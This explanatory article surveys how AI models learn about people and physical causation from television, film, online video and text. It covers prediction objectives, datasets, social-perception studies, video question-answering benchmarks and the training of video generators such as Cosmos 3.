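# What AI systems learn about people and the physical world from television, film and other recordings

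## What it means for a machine to learn from recordings

Much of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn about people and the physical world comes from recordings, such as television, films, online video, photographs and written text. A recording is any stored trace of events that a model can take in but cannot affect. People made nearly all of this material to entertain or teach other people, and AI developers later collected it as training data.

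A model trained only on online video can learn from thousands of clips of falling cups without ever holding one. If a new clip starts with an elbow catching a cup near the edge of a table, the model may well predict that the cup will fall and break. But the clips did not record the cup's weight or the grip that would have kept it from slipping, and whether anything in the model corresponds to them is an open question. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), Martin Hebert, a roboticist and dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that chatbots cannot pick up a coffee mug. The task involves geometry, the motion of the hand and contact with the cup, and he calls this "much more complex than just predicting the next word in a sentence."

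### Learning by prediction

Nearly all of these systems learn by prediction. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for good values for them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the training software takes a clip and hides part of it, such as a patch of the picture across several frames or everything after a given moment. The network receives the rest and predicts the missing part. The software compares the prediction with the original, calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, then repeats the process with the next clip.

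Nobody has to write "cup" or "falling" anywhere, because the recording already contains the right answer. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a survey of the field, give a common form of the error for networks that treat a clip as a set of pieces from a fixed visual vocabulary. For one clip, and leaving out any text prompt, it is

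$$-\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(z_i \mid z_{\bar M})$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden pieces, $z_{\bar M}$ stands for the visible ones, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network, with weights $\theta$, assigned to the piece that was really there. A probability of one half for the true piece adds 0.69 to the error; a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. Language models learn in much the same way, except that the hidden piece is the next word.

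When there are too many clips to memorise, a network can keep reducing its prediction error only by learning regularities in them. Some are about how objects such as cups and floors behave, while others are about how people film, such as their tendency to point the camera at whatever is about to move. The error formula does not distinguish between the two, so a network that predicts video well has not necessarily learned much about the world.

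The network turns each input into a representation, a list of numbers that the later steps of the calculation use. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an early system by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber that compressed each image of 64 by 64 pixels into 32 numbers. This discards most of the picture, and what remains depends on the training task. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) studies V-JEPA, a model from Meta with two networks. The encoder turns video into representations, and the predictor uses the visible part of a video to predict the representation of the hidden part. Because the predictor never has to reproduce the hidden pixels, the encoder can drop details that no one could have predicted, such as the exact pattern of shards when something shatters.

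### The terms of the debate

Grounding is the connection between a system's internal representations and the things in the world they represent. A representation of cups is grounded if it responds to actual cups, in a photograph or on a table, and not only to nearby words such as "saucer".

Intuitive physics is the set of everyday expectations that infants show about objects. A baby who watches a cup disappear behind a screen expects the cup to still be there when the screen comes down.

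A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will develop, in some versions given an action. For example, given a cup at the table's edge and the action "push", it should predict a cup on the floor. People in the field disagree over whether the action is essential. Zidan and colleagues list it first among three properties that distinguish a world model from other predictors, along with the ability to run many steps ahead and usefulness for decisions. In their notation, a world model estimates $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the probability of the next state given the present state and the action $a_t$. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also includes the action in his description, quoted by ABC News, that a world model lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions." Fei-Fei Li, founder of the start-up World Labs, defines world models more loosely, as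 models that learn the statistical structure of space and time. A model trained only on recordings can meet Li's description fairly easily, but LeCun's is harder to meet because recordings seldom include the action.

Embodiment means having a body whose movements change what the system senses next, as when a robot leans to one side and a cup's handle comes into view. Intervention means acting to set a variable's value rather than just observing it. For example, someone who wonders whether the cat or the wobbly shelf is breaking the cups can shut the cat out for a week and see whether cups still break.

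### What different recordings keep and lose

Wu and colleagues describe a video as a partial, lossy and time-ordered trace of the world. It is partial because each frame depends on where the camera points. It is lossy because different states of the world can produce the same picture. For example, a full china cup looks the same as an empty one from the side. Unlike a photograph, a video also provides evidence of how things change, through the order of its frames. Recordings vary considerably in how partial and how lossy they are.

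| Kind of recording | What it keeps | What it loses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted television and film | Faces, speech, whole stories with motives and outcomes | Continuous time; uneventful conduct; real consequences, since actors and props stand in for them |
| Amateur online video | Unscripted events, real materials, real accidents | Whatever nobody thought worth filming or uploading |
| Instructional video | Steps in order, hands and tools, a spoken commentary | A close match between the words and the picture |
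| Egocentric video (from a camera on the head or body of the person acting) | Hands, objects in use, long activities from start to finish | The wearer's posture and face; whatever the hands cover; a steady view |
| Still images | Appearance and layout | Motion, order, duration |
| Text | Names, reasons, thoughts, things no camera sees | Most of what a scene looked like, and whatever the writer left out |

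Film is the most heavily edited kind of moving-image recording. Cutting, DeLong and Brunick (2018), in *Temporal fractals in movies and mind*, count 1,327 shots in *Back to the Future*, which runs for just under two hours, so there is a cut about every five seconds. *Facial expression, size, and clutter* reports that, across 24 popular films, the widest shots last roughly 8 seconds on average and the tightest roughly 2.5. A network that learns from film has to learn that a cup still exists after a cut removes it from view.

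Amateur video has no such editing rules, but people choose what to post. In *Hollywood in Homes*, Sigurdsson, Varol and colleagues (2016) searched YouTube for everyday actions such as "drinking from a cup" and got entertaining, often atypical clips. They explained that "boring videos have no viewership." *STAIR Actions* (2018), which presents a collection of home videos, reports that people enter and leave rooms in many YouTube videos, but no uploader tags the moment. The missing tags matter less for a model that learns from the frames themselves than for one that depends on titles and tags.

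In instructional videos, someone explains what is going on, so *HowTo100M* (2019) gathered 15 years' worth of them and used the narration in place of handwritten captions. But the narration often doesn't match the picture. In one example from *What You Say Is What You Show* (2023), the speaker says to fold the paper in half, but the clip shows no folding.

Egocentric video comes closest to the experience of the person acting. Deng and Zhou (2026) write in *HumanNet* that it shows contact between hand and object and the visible results of each movement, while footage from outside is better for posture, surroundings and other people. But egocentric video has been scarce. Ego4D, for years the standard collection, holds 3,670 hours from 931 wearers, while HowTo100M is about 36 times as long. Deng and Zhou have since assembled a million hours from both viewpoints, so scarcity may soon no longer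 be an obstacle.

More hours of the same kind of footage would still leave out force, touch and weight. For *OPENTOUCH*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) had people handle everyday objects while wearing a glove with pressure sensors. In one sequence, three frames show a hand resting on a chair in almost the same pose, and only the glove's readings show that in the third frame the hand is pushing hard enough to move the chair. The whole dataset is 5.1 hours long. *TouchAnything* (2026) points out that Ego4D has no dense touch measurements, and *ACE-Data-0* (2026) reports that the large natural collections do not continuously measure contact or the state of the whole body.

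Some of the missing information can be recovered. In *TouchSight*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the force on each part of the hand from egocentric video alone, using 500 hours of pressure-glove recordings to supply the correct values during training. On the kinds of tasks included in training, the correlation between estimated and measured force was 0.36 without those recordings, 0.70 with a tenth of them and 0.76 with all of them. The video therefore contains clues to force, but the network learned to use them well only with direct force measurements, which ordinary video doesn't include.

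Recordings also don't let a model choose its own movements. Footage from a head camera shows the wearer's turns as motion in the picture, and some datasets add motion-sensor and eye-tracking data. But a model trained on this footage cannot turn the other way to see what else was there.

### Names, conduct and matter

A model that learns from recordings might learn three different things. It might learn what people call things, such as which objects are cups. It might also learn how people behave, for instance that a host offers a guest a full cup, and how matter behaves, for instance that a china cup dropped on a tiled floor is likely to break. The everyday phrase "understands video" covers all three, but the test results suggest treating them separately.

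Naming objects is the easiest thing for a model to learn from recordings. Zamani and Ziaeetabar (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*, review models that take in video and answer in text, and conclude that these identify visible objects more reliably than they interpret actions or intentions. Changing a single verb in a description can be enough to make them fail. Garrido and colleagues showed two large models of this type, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, pairs of clips in which one clip was physically impossible. The models picked out the impossible clip barely more often than untrained networks did, while V-JEPA, which learned from video frames alone, without language, did clearly better. The two language models date from 2024 and are well behind today's, but the result shows that a model can have a large vocabulary and still lack physical expectations.

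In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025), representations computed from written captions matched human judgements of social scenes better than any pretrained video model did. The suggested reason is that friends boxing for fun and strangers fighting in anger move in similar ways, and a caption records the difference. Further training let the video models capture some of the social information that the captions missed. The models tested in *SocialReasonBench* (2026), which uses narrative videos, were better at recognising intentions and emotions than at working out what caused an event or how it might have gone otherwise.

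*Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (Gu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to measure what models understand about both people and the physical world. The team wrote 8,000 questions about real videos, some on how objects move and some on what the people are trying to do. The best of 27 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 57%, while eleven human annotators averaged 91%. The models' errors did not come mainly from failing to see what was in the videos. For 200 of the questions, the team added a simpler one that checked whether the model had recognised something in the same frames that it needed for the full question. Six of seven models got 70% to 86% of these simpler questions right, at least 32 percentage points above their scores on the full questions.

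Gu and colleagues then trained copies of one small model on equal-sized sets of examples. Examples about people's goals raised the model's score on goals by 7.3 points and its score on physical dynamics by 1.4. Examples about physical dynamics raised its score on dynamics by 6.0 points and its score on goals by 4.3. A model's learning therefore depends on the subject of its examples, although some of it carries over to other subjects. In this experiment, more carried over from dynamics to goals than from goals to dynamics.

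Across the 27 models, those that scored higher in one category usually scored higher in the others, and a single underlying factor accounted for nearly all the variation. A high score on naming or conduct is therefore weak evidence of competence with matter, and is no substitute for testing it directly.

### Where the views divide

Researchers draw very different conclusions about how far recordings can take a machine, and four views cover most of the ground.

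- A model that predicts enough video, down to the pixels, will learn how the world works along the way, an idea that gained attention when OpenAI presented its video generator Sora as a form of world simulation.
- Prediction is the right method but pixels are the wrong target, so models should predict abstract features of what comes next, as LeCun proposes and V-JEPA does.
- Recordings and words together can ground a system's concepts without a body, despite the old objection that symbols explained only by other symbols never reach the world.
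- Understanding the physical world requires acting in it, a stronger claim than the one in the title of an opinion paper, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025).

These are not four exclusive camps. Someone can hold the third view about the meaning of "cup" and the fourth about the skill of catching one. They part on five questions, each of which has evidence bearing on it:

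1. Do models that only watch notice when something impossible happens, and does it matter whether they predict pixels or features?
2. Can video models predict what will happen next in situations unlike those in their training clips?
3. How far do recorded media differ from the world they show, and does more footage correct the difference or repeat it?
4. Do language models take up the conduct they find in stories?
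5. Can watching teach cause, effect and physical skill, or does that take intervention?

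## How machines learned about people from television and film

Television and film show people greeting one another, quarrelling, lying and making up, so researchers have long used them to teach machines how people behave. In a widely reported early attempt from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Vondrick, Pirsiavash and Torralba (2015) trained a neural network on television shows. They then gave it single frames from clips it had not seen, and it had to predict whether two people would hug, kiss, shake hands or high-five one second later. They presented the paper, *Anticipating Visual Representations from Unlabeled Video*, at a conference in 2016.

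### Predicting a greeting

The team downloaded more than 600 hours of television shows from YouTube and used the footage without any labels. For each frame, the network had to predict something about the picture one second later, but not its pixels. An older network, AlexNet, had already learned to recognise objects in photographs, and as part of that calculation it turns each image into a representation of 4,096 numbers. The new network received the present frame and predicted the representation that AlexNet would compute for the future one. Training searched for the weights $\omega$ that minimise

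$$\sum_{i,t} \lVert g(x_t^i;\omega) - \phi(x_{t+\Delta}^i)\rVert_2^2$$

where $x_t^i$ is the frame at time $t$ in video $i$, $\phi$ is AlexNet's representation of a frame, $g$ is the new network's prediction, and $\Delta$ is the gap of one second. Two pictures of a hug can differ in almost every pixel, because the lighting, clothes and camera angle differ, and still have fairly similar representations. The network can therefore be roughly right about a hug without predicting the colour of anyone's shirt.

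A network trained to minimize squared error can predict poorly when several futures are possible. If half of all scenes like the present one lead to a kiss and half to a hug, the prediction with the smallest average error lies midway between the two and may not correspond to anything people do. Vondrick and colleagues therefore trained three networks that shared their early layers but made separate predictions. They first assigned each training frame to one of the three networks at random. They then trained each network on its own frames, reassigned each frame to the network whose prediction was closest to the real future, and repeated these two steps several times. The networks came to make different predictions where the future was uncertain. For one couple about to embrace, two networks predicted a kiss and the third predicted a hug.

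The network's predictions were lists of numbers. To link them to named actions, the team used a separate collection of 300 television clips that other researchers had labelled with the four actions. The team trained a classifier on some of these clips to match representations to actions, then tested it on the rest. The classifier worked best when trained on the network's predictions instead of real frames, because it could then compensate for the network's regular mistakes.

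| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Best classifier trained on the labelled clips alone | 36.2% |
| One predicted future | 40.0% |
| Three predicted futures | 43.3% |
| Three predicted futures, trained on sports and tutorials instead of television | 43.6% |
| One person, on average | 71.7% |
| Majority vote of twelve people | 85.8% |

The unlabelled video helped only modestly. The network beat the best classifier by seven percentage points, but its score varied by nearly five points from one division of the clips to another. It is also doubtful that the gain came from television in particular. A network trained on 400 hours of other web video, mostly sports and tutorials, did just as well once the classifier had adapted to it. Without that adaptation it scored 29.1%, against 35.4% for the network trained on television. Much of what the networks learned was probably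 general, such as how a picture of moving people tends to change over a second.

Press accounts disagree about whether the sitcoms were used for training or testing. MIT News' *Teaching machines to predict the future* describes a system trained on YouTube videos and on shows such as *The Office* and *Desperate Housewives*. According to CBS News' *How do you teach human interaction to robots?*, the system was trained on random YouTube videos and tested on the sitcoms. The paper shows that the 600 hours of training video were popular television shows that the team had found on YouTube, and that the labelled test clips also came from television. The team searched for overlap between the two sets and found none.

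The same method also worked to some extent for objects. The team trained a version on first-person video of household activities to predict which objects would appear five seconds later. They measured its average precision, which is 100 if the network ranks every frame that precedes the object above every frame that doesn't. Its mean score was 10.7, compared with 8.2 for the best alternative and 1.2 for guessing, and its score for cups was 16.4.

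A network could do well on the greeting test by learning how greetings look on screen, without learning why people greet each other. Vondrick told the Canadian broadcaster CBC, in a remark that MIT News reproduces, that the algorithm learns that an outstretched hand means a handshake is coming. That cue is often enough to choose correctly among four actions, and a network can use it without any information about how the two people know each other. One of the network's errors came in a comic scene where one man goes for a handshake and the other for a high five. The scene is funny because the two men want different greetings, but the test measures only whether the network predicts which greeting comes next.

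### Falling back on a general concept

Vondrick later moved to Columbia University, where he and two doctoral students took a different approach to uncertain futures. *Learning the Predictability of the Future* (Surís, Liu and Vondrick, 2021) starts with a scene from *The Office* in which two people are about to shake hands or high-five, and nobody could tell which. The network makes a single prediction, which becomes more general when the future is less certain. Here it should predict a greeting, which covers both possibilities.

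To get this behaviour, they changed the geometry of the space in which the network makes its predictions. Each representation is a point inside a ball of radius 1, and the distance between a prediction $\hat z$ and the true representation $z$ is

$$d(\hat z, z) = \cosh^{-1}\left(1 + 2\,\frac{\lVert z-\hat z\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert z\rVert^2)(1-\lVert \hat z\rVert^2)}\right)$$

Near the edge of the ball, the terms in the denominator approach zero, so points that look close together are far apart. This hyperbolic geometry resembles a tree. It has a lot of room near the edge for specific actions, which are like twigs, and the shortest path from one twig to another runs back towards the trunk.

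Suppose "handshake" and "high five" both lie 0.9 from the centre, in directions at right angles to each other. The point halfway between them is 0.64 from the centre in ordinary flat geometry, but only 0.41 with the hyperbolic distance. When a network is uncertain between the two actions, predicting the halfway point reduces its expected error, so uncertainty moves its prediction inwards, to where the general concepts lie. The distance from the centre indicates how specific the prediction is. As the network is shown more of a video, its predictions move outwards.

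Nobody gave the network a hierarchy of actions during this training. It learned the words for actions afterwards from a smaller set of labelled clips, as in the MIT experiment.

The benefit depended heavily on the kind of video. When the network had to name a gymnastics routine from an incomplete recording, it was right 82.5% of the time, against 68.2% for the same design with ordinary geometry. When it had to predict the gymnast's next move, it named the exact move only 13.4% of the time, against 10.1%, but it scored 66.6 out of 100, against 52.0, on a measure that gives most credit for getting the general category right. Gymnastics suits the method well because it has an official hierarchy of events and moves. On clips from Hollywood films, the two designs were nearly equal, at 23.1% and 21.8%, and always choosing the most common action would have scored 17.1%.

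Here too, the publicity and the paper differ on the training material. Evarts (2021) writes in Columbia's announcement, *AI Learns to Predict Human Behavior from Videos*, that it included shows like *The Office*. Surís and colleagues list a collection of 1,100 films and a large set of online videos of human actions, and mention the sitcom only as the source of their opening example. They also report that the film clips most predictable to the network were mostly close-up conversations, while the least predictable were mainly action scenes. This pattern partly reflects how directors shoot films, and would not necessarily hold for conversations in real life.

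### Lips and subtitles

Broadcasts also provided footage of people speaking with their mouths visible, along with subtitles that give the words. In *Lip Reading Sentences in the Wild* (2017), Joon Son Chung and colleagues trained a lip-reading network on more than 100,000 sentences from British television and reported that it outperformed a professional lip-reader on BBC footage. Lip reading is easier to learn from recordings than social understanding because subtitles supply a correct answer for nearly every mouth movement, while films have no comparable track stating what each character wants.

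Subtitles also became training data. In 2024 Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic* investigated a dataset taken from OpenSubtitles, a website where volunteers upload subtitle files. He found dialogue from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes, and reported that Apple, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that had used it to train AI systems. Language models have therefore learned from a great deal of screen dialogue without seeing the pictures. Dialogue is useful because ordinary web pages contain relatively little back-and-forth conversation. But a subtitle file contains only the spoken words and their timing, and usually doesn't name the speaker. If a character says "fine" while slamming a door, the file doesn't record the slam.

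### Social meaning in three seconds

Garcia, McMahon and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University have tested more directly whether networks that learn from pictures pick up the social content of a scene. In *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (2025), they used 250 silent three-second clips of people in everyday situations. At least ten people had rated each clip for features such as the size of the space, how far apart the people were, whether they were communicating, and how pleasant or intense the scene felt.

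The study covered 348 image models, 8 video models and a smaller group of language models. For each model, the team fitted a simple formula that converts the model's representation of a clip into a predicted rating, so no model had to answer a question. They fitted the formula on 200 of the clips and tested it on the other 50. If a simple formula can predict a rating, the representation must already contain the relevant information in an accessible form.

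Many of the vision models predicted the size of the space about as well as the agreement between human raters allows. They did much worse on actions and social interaction, and model size and training type made little difference. The language models received only written captions, but on average they still did better than image and video models at predicting whether the people were acting together and how intense the scene was.

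However, the captions helped the language models considerably. The people who wrote them had watched the clips and were instructed to describe "the actions and interactions", so they had already done the social interpretation. The language models also did not seem to need the full meaning of a caption. When Garcia and colleagues shuffled the words, most predictions got no worse, although those about acting together did. A word such as "talking" is good evidence of communication wherever it appears. The result therefore shows a gap in vision models more clearly than it shows social understanding in language models.

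The study also compared the models with brain scans of four people watching the same clips, and the ranking reversed. Video models best predicted activity in several regions that respond to movement and bodies. The language models did poorly, which suggests that captions omit much of what the brain extracts from a moving scene.

Part of what the vision models lack is quite simple information about how people's bodies are positioned. Qin and Isik (2025), in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, used software to estimate the position of each person's joints in three dimensions. These positions predicted the social ratings better than most of the more than 350 vision models did. They did better than 99% of the models at predicting ratings of whether two people were facing each other, and better than 76% at predicting ratings of whether they were communicating.

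Qin and Isik then reduced the 270 numbers describing the joints to twelve, which gave each person's position and the direction they were facing. The twelve numbers predicted human ratings almost as well as the full set. Removing depth lowered the average correlation with those ratings by 0.29. Adding the twelve numbers to the vision models' representations improved nearly all of the models on facing and most on communication. Many vision models therefore lack easily usable information about where people stand in depth and which way they are turned.

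This finding also shows that the ratings are a limited test of social understanding. Twelve numbers about position and direction can't capture whether one person owes the other money or is pretending not to recognise her. If those numbers are enough to predict whether people seem to be interacting, a model can score well on these ratings without knowing anything about motives. Qin and Isik say that judging motivations and intentions probably needs more than these features. Their method also averages each person's position over the clip, which discards gestures and timing.

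Vision models can learn some of the missing social structure from fairly little human feedback. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, another Johns Hopkins study, 245 participants watched the clips three at a time and chose the one in which people were doing something different from the other two. They made 49,484 judgements in total. Garcia and Isik used the judgements on 200 clips to adjust less than 2% of the weights in several video models, so that clips people considered similar would have similar representations.

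They tested the models on the other 50 clips, measuring how much of the variation in human similarity judgements each one explained. Because people don't fully agree, the practical maximum was 0.213. Training on the human judgements raised the score of a version of V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to the V-JEPA model described earlier, from 0.058 to 0.165, while the best caption-based model reached 0.134. As a control, they trained the same model to reproduce the similarities between captions instead of the human judgements. It reached only 0.123, so the extra gain didn't come from copying the captions. The clips contained social information that ordinary video training had left unused, even though the original V-JEPA 2 had trained on roughly a million hours of video. The participants came from a US university research platform and had an average age of 19.5, so the "human" judgements are those of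 a rather narrow group.

Most of the models in these studies only produce representations, but the vision-language models that Gu and colleagues tested also performed much worse than people.

### Questions about episodes and films

A more demanding test is to show a model a story and ask what happened. *MovieQA* (2015) was an early set of 14,944 questions, each with five possible answers. The questions covered 408 films, but clips were available for only 140. The question writers worked from plot summaries, and *DeepStory* (2017) objected that they had not watched the films and that models could answer most of the questions from text alone. A high score would therefore not have shown that a model could follow a film by watching it. Scores were low anyway. *Recent Advances in Video Question Answering* (2021) reports that the best accuracy rose from about 35% to about 45%, where guessing gives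 20%.

A larger dataset, TVQA, is based on television. *Progressive Attention Memory Network for Movie Story Question Answering* (2019) describes it as having 152,500 questions about clips of 60 or 90 seconds from six series, including *Friends*, *House* and *The Big Bang Theory*. Clips this short test whether a model can follow a scene, but not whether it remembers what characters did in earlier episodes.

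Current tests use whole series. *DramaVQA* (Huo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 20,000 multiple-choice questions about 12 television dramas that run for 466 hours in total. A language model drafted the questions and people checked them against the video. To prevent models from answering without watching, the team kept only questions that three language models all got wrong from the text alone. Each question is about a passage of a minute or so, and the team can show a model anything from a few minutes around that passage to the entire series before asking it.

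On a subset of about 1,000 questions, with 256 frames from each video, two of the commercial models scored as follows. Guessing gives 16.2%.

| Average length of video | Average gap between frames | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 minutes | 2 seconds | 77.5% | 67.2% |
| 43 minutes | 10 seconds | 61.2% | 45.2% |
| 9.3 hours | 2 minutes | 43.9% | 29.9% |
| 38.9 hours | 9 minutes | 37.1% | 27.6% |

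Gemini 3.5 Flash came close to the human score of 81.0% on the 7.6-minute videos. Its score fell by more than half when the video was a whole series, but this is weak evidence that it can't follow a long story, because with nine minutes between frames it often receives no picture from the passage in question. Huo and colleagues conclude that models need a way to search and remember long videos instead of taking in a fixed number of frames at once. Many of their questions are about visible details, such as where something is or how many there are, so even the score on short videos measures much more than an understanding of people.

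Other tests cover connections between distant events. *SagaQA* (2026) has questions about 20 consecutive episodes, or roughly 20 hours of television, and an average question takes four reasoning steps to answer.

*LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model understands why characters act as they do. Its 6,327 questions concern what characters in 94 recent films believe, including false beliefs and beliefs about what other characters think. One question is how Logan's trust in Wade has changed by a late scene in *Deadpool & Wolverine*. Wade promises early on that an agency can repair Logan's ruined world, and later admits that he isn't sure it can. Near the end, Logan sees the agency decline to change his past. To explain Logan's attitude, a model has to track what he has been told and what he has found out over more than an hour of film.

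The models answer in their own words, and a language model compares each answer with a list of claims that a complete answer should contain. The main score is recall, the share of essential claims that the answer includes. An answer that states three of four essential claims has a recall of 75%.

Shaar and colleagues tested four families of open models but none of the leading commercial systems. Even a model given the full screenplay fell well short of complete answers, and the best model without it had barely half the recall. A model with the screenplay does not have to recognise faces and actions, so much of this difference probably comes from the difficulty of extracting the story from the film. Something else must explain why answers were incomplete even with the screenplay. The models may have trouble assembling an explanation from several scenes, or they may give shorter answers than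 the scoring rewards.

The scoring is somewhat uncertain because language models wrote the questions and the lists of claims. Two people checked 494 of the claims and agreed that the screenplay supported 80.4% of them. Some answers may therefore have lost marks for omitting things they didn't need to include.

In this collection, a film's subtitles come to about 14,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and its screenplay to about 31,000. Models that received the video did better than models that received only subtitles or written descriptions of the scenes, an advantage that earlier tests of long videos had not shown. Questions about belief seem to depend on visual evidence that subtitles can leave out, such as who was in the room when someone told a secret.

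Answers lost most of their marks for omissions. An answer can correctly state that Logan no longer trusts Wade and still score poorly because it leaves out the promise and the later admission that explain why.

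## The view that predicting enough video teaches the world's workings

The MIT network that learned from television predicted only a rough description of a scene one second later. A video generator has to produce every frame of a clip, including the faces, furniture and lighting. Many developers expect it to learn how the world works by doing so.

Supporters of this view argue that footage of a falling cup depends on the cup's shape, the lighting, gravity and the hardness of the floor. Learning a rule such as "unsupported objects fall" therefore improves a network's predictions for many clips. The more varied the footage, the less a network gains from rules that work in only one kind of scene. They conclude that a large enough network that keeps improving on varied enough footage will eventually represent the objects and forces that produced it, because no other method would predict the footage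 so well.

### From Sora to Cosmos 3

OpenAI introduced its video generator Sora in February 2024, in a report called *Video generation models as world simulators*. Sora often kept people and objects consistent when the camera moved or something temporarily hid them. OpenAI had not programmed it with rules about objects or three-dimensional space, and attributed these abilities to scale. The company concluded that building larger video generators was a promising way to create general simulators of the physical world. It also admitted that Sora got many basic interactions wrong, such as glass shattering.

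Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a broader claim in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025). They argued that video generators should develop a general understanding of vision, much as language models learned to translate, summarise and write code mainly by predicting text from the web. They reasoned that both are large networks trained on a prediction task with web-scale data. "Zero-shot" means that the model attempts a task from an instruction alone, without training on that task.

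By 2026 the view was common enough that a survey, *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), stated as an observation that leading video models had learned about gravity and the persistence of objects "without explicit physical instruction." In June 2026 the chip-maker NVIDIA published *Cosmos 3*, a report on a family of models, intended for robots and self-driving cars, that generate text, images, video, sound and actions. NVIDIA holds a weaker version of the view. It trains the models first on an enormous amount of ordinary video, but says this only teaches them to "extrapolate likely motion", so it later adds footage with recorded actions.

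### How a video generator trains

The training of Cosmos 3 has three steps, which the software repeats for each clip.

First, a separate network compresses the clip by turning each block of 32 by 32 pixels, across four frames, into one piece, which is a list of numbers. An eight-second clip of 189 frames at 832 by 480 pixels has about 75 million pixels, which the network reduces to 18,720 pieces. The generator works only with these pieces. NVIDIA took the compressor from an earlier video model and kept it fixed.

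Second, the software mixes the compressed clip with random noise:

$$x_\sigma = \sigma\,\epsilon + (1-\sigma)\,x_0$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean compressed clip, and $\epsilon$ is a set of random numbers of the same size, drawn from a bell curve. The noise level $\sigma$ ranges from 0, where the mixture is the original clip, to 1, where it is pure noise.

Third, the network receives the mixture and predicts how to undo the mixing. As $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from the clip to the noise, and its rate of change along that line is always $\epsilon - x_0$. This is the velocity, and the network has to predict it. The method is called flow matching, and its error, or loss, is

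$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(x_\sigma, \sigma, c) - (\epsilon - x_0)\rVert^2$$

where $v_\theta$ is the prediction of the network with weights $\theta$, and $c$ is the information it may use, such as a caption or the first frames of the clip. The double bars and the square mean that the software squares the error in each number and adds up the results. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over clips, noise and noise levels. Any opening frames that the network receives clean do not count towards the error.

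A network that predicts the velocity correctly can recover the clip by subtracting $\sigma$ times the velocity from the mixture. For example, if the clean value is 2, the noise is −1 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, then the mixture is 0.5 and the velocity is −3. The subtraction gives 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, the original value.

To make a new video, the software starts from pure noise and uses the network to predict the velocity. It takes a small step back along that direction, predicts again, and continues until no noise remains. The compressor's other half then turns the pieces into pixels. Squared error pushes predictions towards the average of several possible futures, which was a problem for the MIT team. Taking many steps reduces this problem. The first step still points towards an average, but each step makes some futures more compatible with the mixture than others, so the process usually produces a hug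 or a kiss instead of a blur between them.

The noise level determines what the network can learn from an example. It can restore the texture of a tablecloth from nearby pixels when there is little noise, but with a lot of noise it has to generate the scene's layout and movement. NVIDIA therefore shifts the noise levels upwards for higher-resolution video, so that at the highest training resolution a sampled noise level of 0.5 becomes 0.83. Later in training it raises this to 0.91, partly to improve motion.

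### What the loss leaves open

As with simpler prediction errors, a network can reach a low loss without learning much about the world. If a falling cup covers four pieces of the picture for one second of that eight-second clip, it accounts for 24 of the 18,720 pieces, or about 0.13%. The network can reduce its error much more by predicting the wallpaper better than by predicting the fall correctly. Concerns like this are one reason other researchers prefer to predict abstract features instead of pixels.

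The caption can also supply information that the generator would otherwise have to predict. In *Cosmos 3*, a model that has seen the whole clip writes the caption, which covers movements, interactions and physical changes. If the caption mentions a cup that falls and breaks, the generator doesn't need to predict the fall from the cup's position. NVIDIA withholds the text from only 10% of training examples. Wang and colleagues raise the same doubt about generation, where an apple may fall because the model has learned how apples move or "simply because the text prompt told it to."

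The network also does not have to reason from earlier events to later ones. When Cosmos 3 processes one piece of a video, it can use every other piece, including those from later frames. The later frames are noisy during training, but they may still contain traces of a broken cup, which the network can use to fill in the cup's fall. Wang and colleagues argue that models with this design lose the ability to infer causes along a sequence.

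None of this prevents a network from learning physics, but one that has only learned enough typical falls may reach an equally low error.

### Choosing the footage

The view depends on scale and variety, so it matters what goes into the training set. NVIDIA began with three billion raw videos and ended up with 347.7 million clips for the first stage of training. That is about one clip for every nine videos, even though a long video can yield many clips. *Cosmos 3* describes the process in some detail:

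1. Software detects changes of shot and cuts each video at those points, then removes black borders and converts the clips to a standard format.
2. A network turns each clip into a representation. The software sorts the clips into 20,000 groups and removes those that are nearly identical to another clip in their group.
3. Other models assign each clip to one of 47 categories and score its visual appeal, its technical quality and its suitability for training. They also check for about 100 kinds of defect. Split screens, rotated pictures and videos in which nothing moves lead to rejection, while text overlays and motion blur do not.
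4. A captioning model fills in a fixed form for each clip, with entries for the subjects, background, lighting, camera work and events. NVIDIA found that captions in ordinary prose were usually accurate but left out too much.

Each of these choices affects what the generator can learn. Cutting at shot changes gives it continuous stretches of time, but removes the places where a network would have to keep track of a cup from one shot to the next. Rejecting static videos saves computing time, but leaves a training set with more movement than the real world, where most cups sit still most of the time. This may be part of why Veo 3, the Google DeepMind model that Wiedemer and colleagues tested, tends to keep things moving after it has finished a task, although Google has not made its filters public.

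Sound needs extra care because a narrator's voice describes a scene without being part of it, and background music can drown out the noise of a cup hitting the floor. NVIDIA had 138.9 million clips with usable sound and kept 18.8 million of them for the second stage, after removing much of the music and the speech that didn't come from a visible face.

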